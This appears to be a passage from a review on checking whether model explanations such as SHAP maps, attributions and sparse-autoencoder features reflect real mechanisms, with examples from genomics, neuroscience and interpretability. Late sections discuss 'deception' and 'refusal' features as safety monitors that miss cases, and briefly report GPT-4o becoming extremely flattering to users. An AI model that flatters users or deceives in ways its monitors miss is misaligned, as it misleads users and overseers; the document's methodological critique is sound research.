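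For antibiotics, the explanation may be a substructure, a part of the molecule that accounts for the network's prediction. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Wong and colleagues (2023) used such substructures to discover a new class of antibiotics. The class works against two groups of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA, and treated infections in mice. The experiments tested whether the compounds work, but not whether the substructure is the reason they do.

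Wong and colleagues also tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in classes suggested by the substructures. This comes closer to testing the explanation. However, they used the same networks to choose the compounds and identify the substructures, so good predictions could produce this pattern even if the substructure were only a marker for another part of the molecule. A stricter test would compare compounds that contain the substructure with compounds that lack it but have the same predicted activity. Chemists could also change only the substructure in some molecules and only the surrounding structure in others. Even if the substructure proved necessary, it would take other experiments to identify the part of the bacterium it acts on.

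### How living systems hide or exaggerate an effect

Redundancy can hide an enhancer's role, as it did for the two interchangeable motifs in a network. Perturbing both redundant elements, separately and together, as at Btbd11, can reveal that role, and a model can suggest which pairs to try.

Compensation takes time, so the result can depend on when and how quickly the researcher makes the change. Hu and colleagues describe an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song immediately disrupted the birds' singing. Permanently removing the region also disrupted singing at first, but the birds then recovered. Someone who saw only the sudden disruption might conclude that the region produces the song, while someone who examined the birds long after surgery might conclude that it plays no part.

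Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to downstream effects. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that normally receive the signal, so the immediate loss of song overstates the silenced region's own role. The recovery shows that the bird can eventually sing without the region, but an intact bird may still use it to sing. It therefore helps to use both kinds of perturbation, measure at several times and record activity in downstream regions. In cells, the equivalent is to compare rapidly removing a protein with permanently deleting its gene.

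Off-target effects are changes the experimenter did not intend. A CRISPR guide may direct the enzyme to a similar sequence elsewhere in the genome, and a line grown from one cell inherits that cell's accidental mutations. Using several guides for the same target makes a shared off-target effect less likely. Restoring the original sequence is a better check, because an effect caused by the intended edit should then disappear. For a protein knockdown, the researcher can add back a version of the gene that the knockdown doesn't target.

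A reporter makes it easy to test many sequences, but the eightfold effect of the strong double motif at Cited2 may not carry over to the genome, where the enhancer's surroundings and distance from the gene differ. Editing the genome takes more work, and backup enhancers can hide the effect. Dalal and colleagues used both methods at Rin3. The reporter linked the change to activity, and the genomic edit showed that the change mattered at its normal location in the genome.

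An experiment has low power if it would probably miss a real effect. Suppose repeated measurements of an enhancer's activity have a standard deviation of 10% of its normal value. With two replicates per group, a standard two-sided t-test needs a difference of about 43% to reach significance at the 5% level. The required difference falls to about 23% with three replicates and 15% with five. These figures assume that the sample gives an accurate estimate of the variation, which is unlikely with two replicates. If the true effect equals the required difference, the experiment will miss it about half the time.

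Predicting the direction of the effect beforehand allows a one-sided test, like those Weilert and colleagues used. This lowers the first figure to 29%. Adding replicates usually helps more than switching to a one-sided test, and the control that should stay unchanged also needs more replicates.

### Combining perturbations to separate explanations

Sometimes it takes two perturbations to distinguish the hypotheses. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) on how the brain maintains this activity during a short delay. Li's team briefly silenced the region on one side or both, then watched whether the activity recovered.

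The table lists the results that different explanations predict. In the last explanation, another part of the brain restores the activity, so silencing one side would not have been enough.

| Explanation | After silencing one side | After silencing both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Each side maintains its own activity | The silenced side does not recover | Neither side recovers |
| Each side can maintain the activity and restore the other | The silenced side recovers | Neither side recovers |
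| Each side needs the other all the time | Neither side recovers | Neither side recovers |
| Another part of the brain restores the activity | The silenced side recovers | Both sides recover |

The activity recovered quickly after one-sided silencing but had not recovered by the end of the delay after two-sided silencing. Only the explanation in the second row fits both results. The two sides are partly redundant, and the connection between them lets one restore the other. The two-sided result alone would have left three possible explanations, and the one-sided result alone would have left two.

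But running many perturbations doesn't necessarily lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording (2017) made this point in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, which applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of a 1970s computer chip. The chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Most of these lesions stopped every game or made no difference, but some stopped only one game.

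Jonas and Kording disabled transistors in a chip and found some that stopped only Donkey Kong. They explain that it would be wrong to call these "Donkey Kong transistors", because they perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and the others don't. The experiment was nearly perfect by biological standards, since they could disable any transistor exactly, repeat the test and observe the whole chip. It established that the game depended on these transistors, but it revealed little about what they did, because the outcome measured was whether each game ran.

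A better experiment would start with a hypothesis about the operation a component performs. If a group of transistors adds two numbers, disabling part of it should produce particular wrong sums in any program that uses it, and programs that never add should run normally. An experiment on an enhancer needs the same kind of hypothesis. Measuring only whether a gene's expression falls is like checking only whether the game starts. Dalal and colleagues could also follow what happened to TEAD4 binding between the perturbation and the change in expression.

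### When nobody can make the change

Some experiments are impossible or unethical. Researchers can't assign a person a different sex to see how the retina changes, and they couldn't ethically move a patient's tumour towards fat to see whether it became more dangerous. They can instead grow tumour cells with and without fat cells, in a dish or in mice. This tests the effect of fat cells directly, but human tumours may not respond the same way.

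A natural experiment uses a change that happened for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Ludwig and Mullainathan could randomly alter the faces they showed to volunteers, but not the faces real judges saw. If a jail began letting people wash before their mug shots, researchers could compare judges' decisions before and after the change. They would have to check that nothing else relevant, such as the judges on duty, changed at the same time. A similar jail without the new rule would be a useful comparison.

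Genetic variants provide many natural experiments, because which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits is largely a matter of chance. If a variant changes a feature X and affects the outcome Y only through X, then

effect of X on Y ≈ difference in Y between carriers and others / difference in X between carriers and others

Voight and colleagues (2012) used this approach, known as Mendelian randomisation, to study HDL cholesterol. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. One genetic variant raises HDL with little effect on other blood fats. If the association were causal, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks, but their risk was almost the same as non-carriers' (an odds ratio of 0.99, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.11).

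The approach fails if the variant affects the outcome in another way, or if ancestry influences both the variant and the outcome. People also tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the variant under study may only accompany the one that has the effect. For enhancers, researchers can compare the two copies of a gene within the same cell when only one copy has the variant. Both copies are exposed to the same proteins and environment, which removes many confounders, although neighbouring variants remain a problem.

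Observing changes over time can also help when a clean intervention is available only in a simpler setting. Weilert and colleagues found that regions with cooperating motifs lost accessibility faster when cells lost Oct4. They then examined stem cells turning into neurons, where Oct4–Sox2 motifs gradually become less important, and again found that accessibility fell faster at motifs with partners. Many other things change as a cell becomes a neuron, so this result alone would be weak evidence. The Oct4 experiment is more artificial but less confounded, and the agreement between the two makes it more likely that the effect also matters in normal development.

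## How explanations come to be reported as mechanisms, and how to word the claim

Editing an enhancer takes months, and sometimes no natural experiment exists, so researchers often publish an explanation before anyone has tested it. This does little harm if readers can tell that the explanation is still a hypothesis. But researchers can overstate it when they name a feature or choose the paper's verbs, and later papers and news reports can overstate it further.

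### Names that claim too much

Researchers often name a sparse autoencoder feature after the texts that activate it most. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature with the working label "AI self-disclaimer" in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct. The most common opening among its top texts was "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". A blind repeat of the labelling on the same texts produced two further labels. The researchers also strengthened the feature and read the model's answers. They conclude that such a label can describe when a feature is active but miss how it affects the output.

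Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning because they were more active on reasoning texts than on others. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of these features also became active when they inserted a few typical words or word fragments into text without reasoning. For the remaining features, they used a language model to help find counterexamples, including paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated the feature.

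A wrong feature label does more damage when a later argument depends on it. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested whether strengthening or suppressing features of LLaMA 3.3 70B with labels related to deception and role-play would change the model's claims to have subjective experience. If suppressing "deception" features changes these claims, a reader may conclude that the model had been lying, but this follows only if the label is right.

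As a check, the researchers tested the same changes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that separates factual answers from common misconceptions. This is useful, but a model can repeat a misconception without deceiving anyone. A closer test would compare the features' activity when the model lies about facts it demonstrably knows with their activity when it makes an honest mistake.

### Verbs that claim too much

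Joshi and colleagues measured how often interpretability papers claim more than their methods support. They ranked 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's ladder of causation, once by method and once by wording. "Is decodable from" counts as a claim about association and "mediates" as a claim about an intervention, while "encodes", "stores" and "the circuit" count as stronger still. The wording ranked higher than the method in 53.5% of the claims, or 47.0% when they excused cases that rested only on conventional phrases. The share was the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the overclaiming.

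These figures are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the coding, and when seven language models repeated it with fixed instructions, their figures ranged from 34% to 66%. Researchers also don't agree on what the verbs mean. The coding instructions put "encodes" at the top of the ladder, but the same paper's checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

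A section heading can imply a causal claim that the text beneath it rejects. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, about patients with bleeding in the brain, has a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". The section says that SHAP "does not infer causality" and that readers should treat the interpretations as hypotheses, but someone who skims the headings will miss this. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, about fertility treatment, is clearer. It warns that the high SHAP importance of embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth.

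*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME (LIME fits a simple model around one prediction). About 42.5% of the papers treated the explanations as evidence about the world. In one example, researchers used SHAP to find what drives hotel guests' satisfaction, then used the results to recommend actions to managers.

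Wang and colleagues then tested such readings on simulated data where they knew the true relationships. The explanations often gave the right direction and ranking of effects on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well, mainly because features were correlated. Comparing the explanations of several equally accurate models helped identify the unreliable ones, but agreement between models doesn't rule out confounding.

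### Later papers and headlines

A later paper may omit the original study's caveats or add its own conclusion. *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape* describes how Liang and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a map. Images associated with lymph node metastases formed a cluster, "proving that the model identified relevant features", according to the review. The cluster shows only that the network represents these images as similar. If most of them came from one laboratory, a network that recognised that laboratory's staining could produce the same cluster.

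*Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* contains a subtler example. The review reports that, according to SHAP, certain features of melanoma tumours were "key drivers" of a model's predictions about immunotherapy. This is a claim about the model, and SHAP can support it. But the same sentence connects the result to "actionable biology", a claim that would require evidence that acting on those features helps patients.

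Reviews can also describe such results accurately. In their review of virtual cells, Li and colleagues report that a knockdown supported the role of AKR1C3 in drug resistance, and that the SHAP scores alone would not have been evidence of a mechanism.

Headlines have even less room to state limits. According to one from 2026, an Anthropic tool, a "natural language autoencoder", "translates the thoughts of ai models into language". A paper that cites it has a more cautious title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). A text might be specific enough to identify a pattern of activity without describing what the pattern does in the model, whereas "translates" suggests that the meaning is preserved intact.

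### How often researchers check an explanation

Four reviews counted different kinds of checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Multi-omics Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction and Discovery* (Pilodiya, Noori Hoshyar and colleagues, 2026) covers models that predict types of breast cancer from several kinds of molecular data. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* covers scans and other images, and *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers imaging at the patient's side. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) is based on a search of the whole literature on explainable AI.

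| Field | Studies | Check | Studies that did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer types | 59 | Looked for the selected biology in outside data | 2 |
| Breast cancer types | 59 | Tested whether the explanation was stable or faithful | 1 |
| Cancer imaging | 193 | Relied mainly on experts' opinions of the explanation | 104 |
| Cancer imaging | 193 | Used numerical measures, mostly of the predictions | 10 |
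| Point-of-care imaging | 20 | Tested whether clinicians understood the explanation or acted on it | 0 |
| Explainable AI in general | 18,254 | Ran any study with people | 128 |

The last row probably exaggerates the gap, because the search counted every paper with certain keywords, some of which may not have proposed an explanation method. Also, a study with people tests whether an explanation is useful to them, not whether it describes a mechanism.

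Of the 59 breast cancer studies, 22 used an attribution method and 25 checked whether their genes belonged to known biological pathways. The pathway check is weaker than it looks. In 57 studies, the model predicted labels that a standard test, PAM50, calculates from the activity of a fixed set of genes. All 57 gave the model gene activity as input, and none reported removing the PAM50 genes. An attribution peak on one of those genes may therefore only recover part of the label's definition.

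### What a wrong claim costs

Reporting an explanation as a mechanism can lead a laboratory to run experiments on the wrong target. In the K562 screen, a laboratory that chose genes by their attention edges would probably have found fewer responding genes than one that chose the most variable genes. *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* points out that if a model's training data include databases of earlier genetic findings, its explanations may repeat what curators already entered, and the laboratory would waste effort rediscovering it.

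*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer* warns that heat maps of tissue slides can highlight artefacts such as folds, uneven staining or pen marks. A pathologist may well have put a pen mark next to a tumour, so a map that highlights the mark can seem to pick out the tumour itself, and a doctor may come to trust it.

It isn't clear that maps help people notice such errors. Leavitt and Morcos cite an experiment in which showing people the highlighted parts of an image or question did not help them predict a network's answers, and a later one in which such maps helped only slightly.

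Basing an assurance about an AI system on a feature's label is risky. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe a "refusal" feature that researchers identified using chat data. It failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text. A safety team that monitored this feature could be tracking something other than refusal whenever the input didn't look like a chat.

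Suppose a safety report says, "The deception feature stayed inactive during testing, so the model did not try to deceive." This assumes that the feature tracks deception and that no deception can occur without it. A better statement, with invented numbers, would be: "The feature was active in 90% of 500 scripted lies and 1% of honest answers. It was active in 20 of 2,000 test conversations, and reviewers found no deception in those 20. We have not tested it on unscripted deception." Readers can then see that the feature misses one in ten scripted lies and that its miss rate for other lies is unknown.

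### Matching the sentence to the evidence

The table applies the four claims about a feature to a DNA motif. It starts one step earlier, with a peak that nobody has checked.

| Evidence in hand | Strongest sentence it supports | Test needed for the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A peak over the motif | "The method gave this motif a high score." | Alter the motif in the input, and compare with matched motifs and untrained networks |
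| Altering the motif changes the prediction | 1. "The model's prediction depends on this motif in the sequences tested." | Measure the motif without the model, and see whether it predicts expression in new data |
| The motif predicts expression in new data | 2. "This motif predicts expression in these cells." | Edit the motif in living cells, with controls |
| Editing the motif changes expression | 3. "Changing this motif changes the gene's expression in these cells." | Perturb the protein that should bind it, and measure each step in between |
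| Each step responds as predicted, and rival explanations fail | 4. "The motif raises expression by binding this protein, which recruits that one." | Repeat the tests in other cells to extend the claim |

Someone who studies a language model for its own sake can read "the world" as the model's internals. An ablation then supports a sentence like the third, such as "disabling this head lowers accuracy on these prompts", but not "this is the circuit for the task", because other circuits may perform the same task. A researcher who has shown sufficiency can more safely write "a circuit that is sufficient on these prompts".

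The test also has to match the kind of explanation. *From GWAS Signals to Molecular Mechanisms* recommends reporter assays or precise DNA editing to test attributions to a variant or enhancer. Showing that a whole pathway matters would not confirm that a particular DNA letter does.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that papers also state what has to be true for a causal conclusion to follow. The abstract should state whether the claim is causal and what kind of evidence supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, how each could fail, and what would change if it did. For the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete the "John and Mary" sentence, one assumption is that patching doesn't produce the subspace illusion by activating a dormant pathway.

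Lin and Liu read ten papers chosen for the purpose and found no dedicated section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for 30 more papers, but this adds almost no evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title, which could not have shown a section in the main text. The logic of causal claims supports their proposal more than these counts do.

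### How strict the standards should be

Leavitt and Morcos called for falsifiable hypotheses in 2020. They blamed part of the problem on the appeal of pictures, which can make people feel they understand a network even when the picture is inaccurate. Lee and colleagues also want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, so that developers can find and repair the cause of a known fault. They add that claims should be reproducible, so that they can reveal faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and predictive, so that they can help people anticipate failures nobody has seen yet.

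Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that one neuron determines the masculine article. The neuron may detect doctors, which would make the translation biased, or it may detect men. The training data can't distinguish these possibilities, but testing the model on sentences about female doctors and male nurses can.

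Lee and colleagues judge that no family of methods currently meets all three standards. One row of the table covers concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on concepts that experts have chosen.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
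| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are overall judgements, not measurements, and the verdict on attention is too sweeping. The attention pattern in the bracket experiment was predictive, and the attention-based lists of motif pairs were reproducible, though mostly wrong. The standards are more useful for judging a particular claim than a whole method.

Others doubt that stricter standards would make the research programme succeed. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that networks are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of the detail, including the rare cases where safety failures often occur. The article also points to the field's poor record. For example, Google DeepMind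 gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The argument about size is strong against a complete explanation of a model but weaker against a limited claim, which doesn't have to summarise the whole network. An example of a limited claim is that Claude used an internal "Texas" step to answer one question. But the point about rare cases applies to limited claims too, since a mechanism found on ordinary prompts may not operate on unusual ones.

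The author favours the approach their own team uses, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. It needs the same tests, because successful steering along an "honesty" direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction to represent honesty.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to this kind of doubt without naming the article. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding living things. Potts also lists improvements that came from studying networks' internals, including better image classifiers and better language model designs. Interpretability gets credit for some of these only because Potts defines it broadly enough to include informal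 analysis.

Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety: "I still don't have a success story to point to here." When GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix it.

Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is good evidence of success on another only if it rules out explanations that would work on the first but fail on the second. For models of cells, Li and colleagues suggest a workable compromise in which stronger claims, and errors with more serious consequences, require more evidence.

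### When an untested explanation is enough

Engineers debugging a model can test an explanation by trying the repair it suggests. If a heat map highlights the letters at the edge of an X-ray, they can mask the letters, retrain the network and measure its accuracy at another hospital. They lose little if the map was wrong. A doctor explaining why a model predicted a low chance of a live birth also needs only the first claim, as long as they don't present the explanation as advice on what to change.

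An untested explanation can also help a laboratory choose which experiments to run first. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate enhancers are real and the laboratory can test 100. Testing 100 at random would find about five. If a quarter of the explanation's 100 highest peaks are real, testing those would find 25, even though most of the peaks are wrong. The laboratory should still check that the peaks do better than a ranking that doesn't need the model, such as distance from the gene.

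The decision to run a separate test first depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the explanation is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and s the share of wrong explanations that the test would catch. A test that costs c is worth running if

c < s × p × L

Suppose a knockdown costs $20,000 and catches 80% of wrong explanations, and half of the explanations are wrong. If acting on an explanation means adding a gene to a screen for $500, the knockdown would save 0.8 × 0.5 × $500 = $200 on average, so the laboratory should go straight to the screen. If acting on it means starting a $5 million drug programme, the expected saving is $2 million. This calculation leaves out the chance that a test wrongly rejects a good explanation, which makes a cheap but unreliable test less attractive.

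For an AI system, L is hard to estimate and may fall on people outside the company, but the same reasoning shows why some uses of an untested feature are riskier than others. If a "deception" feature becomes active, the developer can ask someone to read the conversation, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. If the developer cancels other safety tests because the feature stayed inactive, a mistake could affect every user. Potts would base near-term risk assessments on large teams of people and AI systems that try to make the model misbehave, and would use analyses of the model's internal activity to strengthen those tests.
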